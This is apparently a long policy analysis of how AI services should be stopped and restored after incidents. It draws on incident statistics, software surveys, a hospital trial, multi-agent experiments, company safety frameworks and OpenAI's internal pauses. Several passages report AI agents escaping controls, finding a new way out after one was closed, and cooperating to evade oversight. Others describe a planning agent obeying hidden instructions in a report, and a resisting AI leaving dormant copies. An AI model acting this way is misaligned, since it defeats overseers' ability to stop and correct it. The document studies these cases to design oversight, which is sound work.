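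Evaluators with their own access would depend less on what employees dare to report. Perez notes that in September Altman had committed OpenAI to Dario Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes a similar recommendation by the Australian parliamentary committee to place independent experts inside the leading companies, who would report safety findings and incidents. Such an expert could have taken the May and June warnings to OpenAI's leaders before the restart, if the on-call staff had mentioned them or the expert had been able to read the alerts directly.

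## Counts, surveys and trials

Case reports like those on Fable 5 and Hugging Face can't show how often people stop a misbehaving AI system, or whether asking for permission makes a restart safer. Researchers have come closer to answering these questions with a count of incidents, surveys of software teams, a test of escalation criteria, a hospital trial and simulations with teams of AI agents. None of these researchers directly studied the decision to restart an AI service, so most of their findings apply to it only by analogy.

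### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez took the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported AI harms and near harms. The May 2026 copy held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, coded the other 1,400, and dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these (80%), nothing stopped the system. Private organisations decided to stop it in 76 of the other 241 cases, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016. Government agencies and executives ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. An automatic cutoff inside the system accounted for the other 32. The figures don't separate vendors from operators, so they can't show how often the people running a service stopped it themselves.

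Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot at a California shopping mall collided with a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the harm was already over. This rule leaves out withdrawals like this one, after which someone would have had to decide whether to restore service, so counting only the 241 stops probably underestimates the number of restoration decisions in the database.

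Most of the incidents involve harms from information, such as deepfakes and defamation, so the 80% also doesn't mean that four out of five hospitals would leave a faulty tool running. A person who makes a fake video may be using a tool that works as designed, and switching the tool off afterwards would not remove the video.

### Whether authority or technology was missing

Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

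| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Autonomous systems, any harm | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The overall total depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez decided in advance to count harms from AI-generated content on platforms as gaps in authority, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. One of the two coders cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases counted as gaps in authority. Without those 331, there are 175 gaps in authority and 126 in technology, which lowers the share for authority from 80% to 58%. Perez accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, and counting the 331 as technical gaps for that reason would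 give 457 gaps in technology and 175 in authority.

The result for physical harm and autonomous systems is less exposed to this problem, since the rule favours legal gaps and the gaps in these groups were still classed as mostly technical. But Perez hadn't planned that breakdown, and it includes only 35 autonomous systems, half of them vehicles. For an operator with an AI agent, the result suggests checking that the off switch works before deciding who may use it.

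### Two AI models as coders

Perez used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex as coders instead of people. Each read the same reports on every incident without seeing the other's answers. They agreed on whether to keep an incident in 91% of cases, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on what could have stopped it in 60%. The 80% is less impressive because most incidents had no stop, so two coders answering that question at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time.

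Perez resolved some disagreements personally and the rest with publicly preregistered rules, which mostly counted against the article's own argument. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were hard, and changed five. The error rate for the whole set is probably lower, but two models from rival companies can evidently make the same mistake.

The figure of 80% without a stop looks reliable, since it is 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. The figure of 340 unused stops is much less reliable, because the two models' codes differed in 273 of the 972 cases on whether a stop had been available or only possible.

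Perez didn't record whether the stopped systems returned to service, who approved it, or whether the fault recurred. Adding those answers for the 241 stops would give the first rough count of restorations in this database, though it would miss any restart that no journalist reported.

### Outside approval of software changes

The best-known evidence on approval comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a survey programme on software teams that Google later acquired and that is unrelated to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported its early results in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they found that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board released changes more slowly and took longer to restore service, while their changes failed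 just as often as other teams' changes. They concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

The book also found no correlation between performance and requiring approval only for high-risk changes, according to a reader's notes, *book thoughts and notes accelerate*.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) examined the question again, asking almost 1,000 new respondents about the main service they worked on, including how long it generally took to restore after an incident. The analysts sorted the answers into four groups. The best teams typically restored service in under an hour, and the worst took between a week and a month. Respondents whose organisations required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the worst group. The analysts found no evidence that such approval was associated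 with fewer failed changes.

A rollback is a change to a running service, so rules requiring approval for changes can also delay restoring service. DORA's practitioner guide *Streamlining change approval* therefore advises teams to make their normal process fast enough for emergencies too. Its advice is still based on the 2019 finding.

### What the software surveys can't show

The figure of 2.6 partly results from how the analysts grouped the teams. They used four measures, one of which is the time from finishing a piece of code to running it. That time includes waiting for approval, so a slow approval process pushes a team towards the worst group even if it never causes an outage. The figure therefore provides little evidence about restoration time alone.

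Cause and effect could also run the other way. DORA's analysts observe that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so some teams may have boards because their services kept failing. Company size may also distort the comparison. The analysts found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees did worse than smaller ones, and suggested that heavy process and tightly connected software both contributed.

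The finding about failures is more useful because it goes against the purpose of approval boards. But the survey measures failure rates coarsely. It reports the typical rate for the three better groups as "0-15%", so a board that cut failures from 5% to 2% might not show up in the results. Respondents could also count only the failures they had noticed. A team that hadn't noticed its AI tool ranking chest pain below refill requests would have reported a successful release.

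Two other results are more encouraging for operators writing a restart plan. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best group, and those whose organisations acted on lessons from disaster rehearsals were 1.4 times more likely to be in it. Only 40% rehearsed on their live systems at least once a year. The same doubts about cause and effect apply, but writing down the approval steps takes little work, even if it turns out not to help.

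### A stress test of escalation criteria

The surveys cover whether people seek permission too often. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether reporting rules would miss incidents that deserve attention. They wrote eight criteria, based on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance and other fields, and tried them on ten incidents.

An assessor works through the criteria in order:

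- whether AI was a cause;
- whether the subject, such as military use, is excluded;
- whether the incident is on a short list for immediate escalation, such as help with biological weapons or the theft of a model's weights;
- whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor treats them as one;
- how severe the harm is;
- whether it is spreading across borders;
- whether damage in one country is permanent and affects others;
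- whether it was a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere.

The result is "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if others need information or support, and "discard" if no international response is needed. This is escalation between countries, not within a hospital's night shift.

Five incidents met the criteria for escalation, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code. One discarded case concerned an alleged failure to escalate. OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not warn the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The case was excluded because AI had not caused the harm.

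Gomez and colleagues blame missed incidents on four patterns in the design of current rules:

| Pattern | What it can miss | Remedy from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Reports are due only after confirmed harm | A model helps someone towards a weapon, and the developer never learns what happened next | Report certain events regardless of harm, as countries do for smallpox |
| Assessors consider incidents one at a time | Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent | Combine incidents with the same cause, as EU financial firms must |
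| Thresholds are vague or extremely high | A breach harms 10,000 users psychologically but falls short of California's 50 casualties | Set several moderate thresholds that staff can measure |
| Rules assume a single event with a beginning and an end | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate when the rate of harm changes abnormally |

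A weakness of the test is that the same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, with no independent answers to check against. The Grok and ChatGPT cases each reached only level 3 in any one category of harm, below the level 4 that triggers escalation. They passed because the assessors combined many small harms and judged the total to be severe. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors could judge differently. Their method is good at finding gaps in a rule, but ten cases can't show what share of real incidents the rule would miss.

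### Escalating on a change in the rate

The proposal on rates deals with harms that never stop. If half a million people are at risk every week, a rule to escalate whenever harm exists would always be in effect, and people would learn to ignore it. Banks face the same problem with fraud. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues want AI companies to agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and then set such tolerances.

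The vendor of message-sorting tools in the earlier example could do this with simple arithmetic. With 200 clinics, it should expect ten buried urgent messages a day. If cases occur independently, chance alone will produce 20 or more on about one day in 290, so investigating at 20 would mean roughly one false alarm every ten months. If an overnight update doubled the rate, the daily count would have a 53% chance of reaching 20 on the first day and a 78% chance of reaching it on at least one of the first two days.

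A single clinic would see so few cases that it would need months to notice the difference. After a restart, the vendor could use the same count to check whether the rate had fallen back to ten. All of this assumes that clinics find and report the buried messages, and Gomez and colleagues warn that reliable baselines will take a long time to build.

### Emergency teams in 23 hospitals

Hospitals have tested escalation in a randomised trial. Patients who deteriorate on general wards often get help too late, so some hospitals created medical emergency teams of doctors and nurses whom ward staff can call before a patient's heart stops. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to adopt such a team and 11 to carry on as before.

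The 12 hospitals spent four months teaching staff when to call, and attached the calling criteria to every ID badge. Over the next six months, staff called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the new teams and 5.86 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

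The trial was too small to settle the matter. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006) explain in their commentary, *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams*, that the investigators had planned for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in bad outcomes. Bad outcomes were rarer than expected and hospitals more varied, so detecting that reduction would have taken more than 100 hospitals.

Staff also called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. According to the protocol for a later children's trial, *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, fewer than half of the patients admitted urgently to intensive care had met the criteria. Together, these figures imply that the team saw fewer than 15% of urgent admissions beforehand. The earlier trial therefore measured the effect of announcing an escalation system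 more than the effect of using one.

*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed the trial with more favourable results. It found that hospitals with more bad outcomes at the start improved more after adopting a team. The two worst of these hospitals went from 15.4 and 19.8 events per 1,000 admissions to 5.9 and 12.4, while the worst hospital without a team went from 14.4 to 15.0. But the starting figures came from only two months, and hospitals tend to improve after an unusually bad two months anyway. An ordinary comparison of worse and better hospitals found no significant effect on the combined outcome.

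The other, *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*, did find fewer deaths among surgical patients at a single hospital. Staff there had a year's preparation and called the team 48.7 times per 1,000 patients, 5.6 times the rate in the trial. That fits the idea that a team helps only if staff call it often, but surgical patients at one hospital may differ from other patients in other ways.

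The trial gives AI operators reason to doubt that written thresholds are enough. Even if the hospital group printed its criteria for reporting a bad ranking on every nurse's badge, most of the events that met them might still go unreported.

### Too many alarms

Escalating every doubt has the opposite problem, because people can act on only so many alarms. In the triage test by Basu and colleagues, only about 141 of the 729 alerts from the tool described earlier were real. At that rate, a clinic with 100 messages a day would get about 36 alerts, 29 of them false. Nurses who found that four out of five alerts were false would be tempted to open the next one more slowly.

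The emergency-team trial can't show whether staff tire in this way. The EPOCH protocol points out that nobody knows how many patients met the calling criteria and came to no harm. If there were many, following the criteria every time would have sent the team to patients who didn't need it, and the staff who ignored the criteria 70% of the time may sometimes have been using good judgement.

False alarms matter less when they cause little delay. A nurse can dismiss a false alert about one message in seconds, but a needless request to the reviewer who approves restarts joins a queue and, in the earlier calculation, delays other services by days. An operator can therefore set a low threshold for sending alerts and a higher one for requiring the reviewer's approval.

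### Safety leads in teams of AI agents

Experiments on organisational design are much cheaper when the organisation consists of AI agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

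In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked it to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The program could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

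Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 points for two recent Opus models, and five points or less for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well alone, or in one kind of team, will behave well in a different team.

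Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent stuck to its own module. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they did find that it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it. The researchers tried several remedies:

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Gain left after allowing for testing, discovery and attempted fixes |
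|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Group chat | 13 points, possibly chance | 3 points |
| Named safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Written safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

Most of the safety lead's benefit disappears in the last column, which controls for who tested and fixed the program, so the lead seems to have helped by getting those jobs done. The document's benefit hardly changes, and the researchers infer that it worked by making agents more cautious.

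Several measures did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work for safety. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap in the sepsis task, and neither did requiring agents to escalate any safety concern to the project manager, who would decide what to do. One likely reason escalation didn't work is that an agent that has never run the finished program has no concern to escalate. The manager also couldn't edit the program, whereas the safety lead could change any file.

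These results need some caution. A program catches more sepsis mainly by treating more people, so a higher score partly reflects a different trade-off between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues assume the single agent's trade-off is the right one. An AI model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested or fixed anything. In the news task, those behaviours accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. All the models came from one company. Human staff have reputations, fatigue and colleagues, so the experiment is a better guide to running AI agents than to running a hospital.

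### Agreement and conflict

The software surveys and agent experiments give little support to adding reviewers. In the surveys, outside approval was not associated with fewer failures, and in the experiments, reviewing agents did not close the safety gap. In both settings, a reviewer usually looks at a proposed change, but the fault may appear only when the whole service runs. Someone reviewing a restart would probably do better to test the running tool on real messages than to read the engineer's account of the fix.

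The studies are largely consistent on escalation once approval is separated from notification. DORA's analysts want fewer decisions to go to outside boards for approval, while Gomez and colleagues want more incidents reported to governments, and the hospitals in the trial wanted more calls to emergency teams. Work has to wait for an approval board, but a ward nurse who calls the emergency team keeps treating the patient until it arrives.

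The sources disagree over whether a lack of authority is the main problem. Perez's count suggests that it often is. But ward staff in the trial had permission to call and a list of criteria on their badges, and most of the time they still didn't call. One possible explanation, from the agent experiments, is that no one in particular takes responsibility for a duty given to everyone, though the trial didn't test this. If that is right, letting any member of staff restart the tool would work worse than naming one person on each shift to do it.

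### What a direct trial would need

None of these studies compares local with central restoration of AI services. A hospital group could compare them by randomly assigning each restart to the clinic or to a central reviewer, much as the FAA alternated weeks with Boeing.

In the earlier invented figures, review cuts the share of faulty risky fixes from 5% to 2%. The group would need about 1,170 restarts to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, which would take almost four years at six risky fixes a week. Detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.2% in the share of faulty routine rollbacks would take about 12,000 restarts and nearly twenty years.

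The group would notice delays much sooner, within weeks if review adds 12 hours to each restart. Delay is easier to measure than a modest reduction in rare failures, which may help explain why the software surveys found that approval slows teams down but found no gain in safety.

Fifty hospital groups of the same size could collect 1,170 risky restarts in about a month if they pooled their records. Randomly assigning individual restarts, instead of whole hospitals as in the emergency-team trial, would keep differences between hospitals from obscuring the result. The groups would still have to follow each restart for several weeks, because tests can miss faults that only users notice. They would probably exclude any restart in which a fault could kill someone, so the trial would not cover the most dangerous ones.

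## Ways to divide restoration authority

Until someone runs such a trial, organisations must choose restart rules by studying existing plans and working out how each could fail. The best-known plans are the safety frameworks that AI companies publish for their most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one.

### What the AI companies' frameworks cover

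The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly cover the decision to release a model. Each company defines levels of dangerous capability and judges whether its safeguards are good enough for a model that reaches one. A withdrawn model has already passed that judgement, but something has gone wrong since.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of a released model needs a new full assessment only if it has gained meaningful abilities or performance that could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. A model restored with an extra filter has gained no abilities, so this rule alone would not require a new assessment. The company might do one anyway, because it also reviews risk after release and tries to learn from incidents. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section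 thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

At OpenAI, senior safety staff on the Safety Advisory Group review the safeguards. They can recommend a release or ask for more tests, and the company's leaders make the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A withdrawn model would presumably go through the same process before returning to service. The framework may change. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company planned a new one.

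According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy, from 2023, to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. This implied that the pause would end when the safeguards were ready. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can also pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. Anthropic decides when such a pause ends. None of the changes it lists for the three revisions since February concerns the return of a withdrawn model.

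The post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* describes a long literature search, done with Claude's help, that found almost no frameworks setting conditions for resuming work. Companies typically promise to reduce risk "to an acceptable level" without saying what is acceptable. The main exception is the security of model weights, for which the research organisation RAND has defined five levels. The closest proposal for other risks, by Alaga and Schuett, has two thresholds. A company would pause at one and resume only after meeting a stricter one, so that it didn't keep stopping and starting around a single threshold. They don't define adequate safeguards for each dangerous ability, so a company would still have to decide that itself.

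### How OpenAI ended its own pauses

OpenAI's practice is more informative than its framework, because the company ended at least three internal pauses in 2026.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model built for long-running tasks from the few employees using it, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests didn't cover. OpenAI wrote new tests based on those failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

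This kind of replay tests whether the repair would have prevented the incident, so it provides strong evidence about the known fault but little about new ones. OpenAI also chose the situations and graded the misses itself.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately. It also halted some training for two weeks, while its largest planned run stayed on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company wanted evidence from smaller runs before it went ahead with the large one. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run (*Towards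 safety cases for frontier AI training*).

That month another research model got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused the training of its strongest models again. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central stop system that the company has since introduced. A model must get permission from Control Room before it answers any research request, and a stop takes effect within 35 seconds. Every job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it recovers.

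OpenAI could be strict because these were research jobs with no customers waiting. A hospital that copied the last rule would lose its message sorting whenever the permission service went down.

### NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute

NIST's incident response guidance covers computer systems in general and leaves each organisation to decide who authorises recovery. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) builds on this guidance and argues that responders who can't see why an AI system misbehaved tend to shut down far too much. For example, if a company's chatbot has been quoting a document full of personal details, staff who can find and remove that document can keep the chatbot running. Otherwise, they may have to switch off the whole service.

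The institute therefore recommends containing an incident by disabling or replacing as little of the system as possible, such as by swapping one model for another or cutting off one outside data source. This also makes the decision to restart easier to delegate. If a clinic has disabled only the ranking of refill requests, a mistake in turning it back on affects only those requests, so a manager can reasonably decide alone.

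Containing only a small part of a system depends on knowing where the fault is, and early in an incident nobody may know. It is also a poor choice against an agent that is looking for a way out. OpenAI closed one way out in July, and the agents found another the next day. In such a case, responders should stop the whole system and restore it in pieces as they learn more.

In one of the institute's imagined scenarios, an AI model assigned to incident response traces a fault to mislabelled training data, isolates it and restores the affected model to a safe state before any person intervenes. Giving software this authority may be acceptable for returning to a saved version that worked yesterday, but with a newly retrained model, the same software would both make the repair and approve it.

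Another invented scenario shows what can happen when responsibility is unclear. A manufacturer's planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and ships an unauthorised order at night. The developer replies that the model is normal, the supplier mentions an "unexpected command", and nobody finds the cause. The manufacturer goes back to doing the work by hand. The vendor in the hospital case could easily have given the same reply as the developer.

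### When only the vendor has the switch

A bank can be responsible for an AI system that it has no power to stop or restart. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026), written by two specialists at the compliance company Wolters Kluwer, explains that banks usually get their AI from other companies. Often the vendor can take the system offline and the bank can't, even though the bank answers to regulators. Naming a responsible person inside the bank achieves little if the contract gives that person no power over the system.

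Their example is debt collection, where a contractor's AI contacts a bank's customers directly. If the AI starts treating similar customers differently, the bank may learn of it only through complaints, which the contractor may have no duty to pass on. The bank could stop sending new accounts, but the contractor would still hold the old ones.

Duffus and May want contracts to require vendors to give prompt notice of incidents, notice of model changes, a view of the model and its data, and warning of complaints that suggest a fault. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American banking professionals, about 72% named either reporting AI failures to regulators or procedures for switching models off as the area where they felt least prepared. Wolters Kluwer sells help in these areas, but the gap is plausible. In April the American banking regulators excluded generative AI and agents from their new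 guidance on model risk. Duffus and May suggest that banks instead use existing references, such as NIST's AI risk management framework and a free, little-known one for financial services that the Treasury Department and the Cyber Risk Institute worked on together.

The contract terms they propose would tell the bank what is happening without settling who may restart the system. For that, the contract would need further terms:

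- The bank can switch the system off for its own customers, and the vendor can't switch it back on without the bank's consent.
- The vendor keeps the previous version available for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and supplies it within hours on request.
- Before a repaired version returns, the vendor explains what it changed and lets the bank test it on past cases.
- The vendor may stop the system for everyone without asking, but must give the reason and the conditions for its return.
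- Each side names someone who can make these decisions at night.

A small bank may not be able to get these terms from a large AI company. If its own software sends the requests to the model, the bank can at least stop sending them, but it then needs another way to do the work. Duffus and May point out that managers won't use an off switch if that would stop essential work. Having no other way to do the work would also push them to turn a doubtful system back on too soon.

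### Restoring locally and giving notice afterwards

The simplest design lets the duty manager restore the service and tell everyone else later. It suits cases where the fault affected only that service, and staff have found it, reversed it and tested the repair. But the manager may wrongly believe that no other service was affected, or trust the repair too much after a long day.

Someone has to read the notices to catch such mistakes. A central safety team could check each week's notices for faults that appear at several sites. If a fault returned after a local restart, the next decision about that tool could go to the team automatically, while the manager kept authority over other tools.

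### Local rollback, with approval for changed systems

An operator can also let staff roll back to an earlier version on their own, but require a committee to approve any changed system. A rollback can be judged on the old version's record, whereas a change has to be judged on test results. This division fits the earlier calculation, in which review was worthwhile for a new fix and wasteful for a routine rollback.

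Letting staff roll back to an earlier version without committee approval can go wrong. The surrounding software may have changed since that version ran, or the rollback may reopen a security hole that the removed update had closed. Staff under pressure may also call a small new change a rollback to avoid the committee. The operator could define a rollback as restoring an exact copy of the model, instructions and settings that ran within the past 30 days, and require a check for security fixes made since then. The committee would also need a member on call.

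### Two separate approvals

Two approvals are useful if each approver checks something the other can't. The vendor can confirm that it has fixed the cause, and the operator can confirm that the fixed system works on the operator's own cases.

Suppose each of two approvers catches 60% of faults. Together they catch 84% if their checks are independent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), but the second approval adds nothing if both read the same test report. With the invented figures for a risky fix, a second, independent approval would prevent another $12,000 of expected harm, which equals the cost of six more hours of downtime.

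When two people must approve a restoration, each may rely on the other to test the repair. Giving them different written questions would help, as would having each answer before seeing the other's answer. If they work at the same time, the wait is only as long as the slower check.

### Staged return

In a staged return, the operator first restores the system to a few users, and the person in charge decides whether to add more based on how it performs in live use. This limits the harm from a bad repair, but a small first stage can miss many problems.

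If a repaired sorting tool still buried one message in 100, a clinic with 100 messages a day would have a 63% chance of seeing a buried message on the first day and an 87% chance within two days. If the tool buried one in 2,000, the chance would be only 39% over ten days. These figures assume that nurses read every message during the trial, because otherwise they would miss the buried ones.

A hospital group can get more evidence by running past messages through the tool, as in OpenAI's replay. Twenty such clinics would have 60,000 messages from the past month, with records of which ones nurses had treated as urgent. A tool that buried one message in 2,000 would bury about 30 of these, with no risk to patients. The group would still need a live stage, because a replay can't reveal a fault in how the tool handles messages as they arrive.

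Stages also tend to end because time has passed, so the plan should set how many messages nurses must check before the next group of clinics joins.

### Deadlines and restoration by default

Because some reviewers never answer, an operator could have the system restart automatically if the reviewer misses a deadline. This puts the pressure on the reviewer instead of on the people waiting for service, but the only evidence for restarting is that nobody objected in time.

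Restoring service automatically when reviewers miss a deadline would fail when review matters most, because reviewers miss deadlines when they have many cases or a difficult one. Also, if the operator is willing to restart a system that nobody has reviewed, the review probably wasn't needed.

OpenAI has the reverse rule for its own research. TechSpot reports that staff must pause the activity if they can't dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within 30 minutes. For most AI services, it is better to keep the system off and pass the decision to a second reviewer, as suggested earlier.

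Restoring service unless someone objects makes sense for people who are affected but aren't reviewing the repair. For example, a manager could tell the other clinics that sorting will return at four o'clock unless one of them objects. The clinics might know something she doesn't, and their silence wouldn't replace anyone's test of the repair.

### Regulator approval and the gravest cases

Requiring a regulator's approval makes sense when a faulty restart could do great harm to people who have no dealings with the operator or vendor, or when the company has lost the regulator's trust. The regulator should list the conditions for restarting when it orders the stop, and the company should show that it has met them. Without such a list, the company has to negotiate over what counts as a repair, as Anthropic did before Fable 5 returned. A deadline for the regulator's decision would also help,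 provided that the regulator must give reasons for refusing and that, if it misses the deadline, the case goes to a court or a senior official and the system stays off in the meantime.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes three classes of response to the gravest cases, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. Class 0 consists of measures aimed at the system itself, such as isolating it. Class 1 includes shutting down networks or computing facilities, and Class 2 extends to shutting down power supplies or to shutdowns across several countries. The scheme covers only loss of control, so it would not apply to a mistake by the hospital's sorting tool, even a fatal one.

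How service should be restored depends on the kind of incident. If systems have drifted out of control by accident, for instance by reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that are quick to reset, like those on stock exchanges. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, officials should keep the restrictions until they have removed the threat. The system might have left dormant copies on other devices that could restart when the restrictions end, so a quiet network would not be evidence of safety.

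The paper doesn't say who should have the authority to restore service. It can reasonably be read as letting a company reset its own Class 0 breaker after an accident, while requiring a government to lift any Class 1 or Class 2 measure. But it is difficult to tell an accident from deliberate action in time. OpenAI's leaders treated the July outage as a security hole and restarted the test, unaware that their agents were cooperating. Someone should therefore look specifically for signs of deliberate evasion before any quick reset.

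### The way back in ARC-2

Eide and Holt set out a fuller procedure for robots and other autonomous systems. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose that a suspended system should regain its permissions in four steps:

1. In "shadow mode", the system plans its actions, but a person confirms every consequential one before it happens.
2. In a supervised trial, it works under full human oversight for a set time on set tasks.
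3. Auditors examine the record of the incident, the analysis of its cause and the proof of repair before the system is authorised again.
4. If its permission was revoked and not just suspended, it must also pass the whole certification again.

Eide and Holt require recertification tests to include the failure that caused the trouble. Under their proposal, confirmed evidence of drift narrows permissions automatically, but only people can widen them, because an unnecessary restriction is easier to undo than an injury. They recognise that stopping can also be dangerous. A robot that loses power while lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair could drop the patient, so it should reach a safe position or hand over to a trained person before stopping.

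One argument for written recovery rules is that operators who think any suspension will be permanent have a reason to avoid detection instead of correcting the fault. The rules for recovery should therefore be as clear as the rules for suspension.

The argument is persuasive, but it also counts against using all the steps every time. A clinic that faced a trial and an audit after each settings error would have good reason to fix such errors quietly. The length of the restoration process matters to staff at least as much as its clarity. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not tested their framework on real or simulated systems, and they leave open whether the vendor or the operator should grant permission. Shadow mode is still easy to adopt. For example, the hospital's tool could rank messages for a day while nurses kept reading them in order of arrival.

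### Anyone may stop, few may restart

Many safety rules let anyone stop a system but only a few people restart it. Stopping a system unnecessarily is usually safer than failing to stop it when needed, and the person who stopped it may not know whether a repair has worked. Limiting who can restart it prevents a tired manager with a growing queue from turning a faulty tool back on.

It can also discourage people from stopping the tool at all. Suppose that a nurse notices one odd ranking. If the fault is real and she does nothing, it will do $100,000 of harm before someone else notices. If it is a false alarm and she stops the tool, the hospital loses $2,000 an hour until somebody allows it back. Stopping is worthwhile if

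q × $100,000 > (1 − q) × $2,000 × T

where q is the chance that the fault is real and T is the number of hours a false alarm keeps the tool off. If the duty manager can clear a false alarm in an hour, the nurse should stop the tool when q is above 2%. If it takes a 12-hour review, q must be above 19%. If the tool has to wait nine days for the committee, she should leave it running unless she is at least 81% sure.

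The nurse won't calculate this, but she will remember how her colleagues reacted the last time someone switched the sorting off. A slow restart process therefore makes the hospital less safe during the next incident, even if every approved restart is a good one.

Authority to restart a system could depend on whether a fault has been confirmed. If a short check finds nothing wrong, the person who stopped the system or the manager on duty could restart it. Restarting after a confirmed fault would require whatever approval that fault calls for. OpenAI does something similar when its monitor pauses a long-running session. The user reviews what the model did and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

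A user who wants the work finished may dismiss an alarm too easily. OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed a real alarm in June. The hospital should record every dismissal, and if a second alarm about the same tool occurs within a week, send it to someone else.

### Three faults in the hospital inbox

The hospital's clinics share one configuration, so the group first needs to name one duty manager on each shift who may restart the sorting for everyone. It also needs to let any clinic keep its own sorting off. After that, the right procedure depends on the fault.

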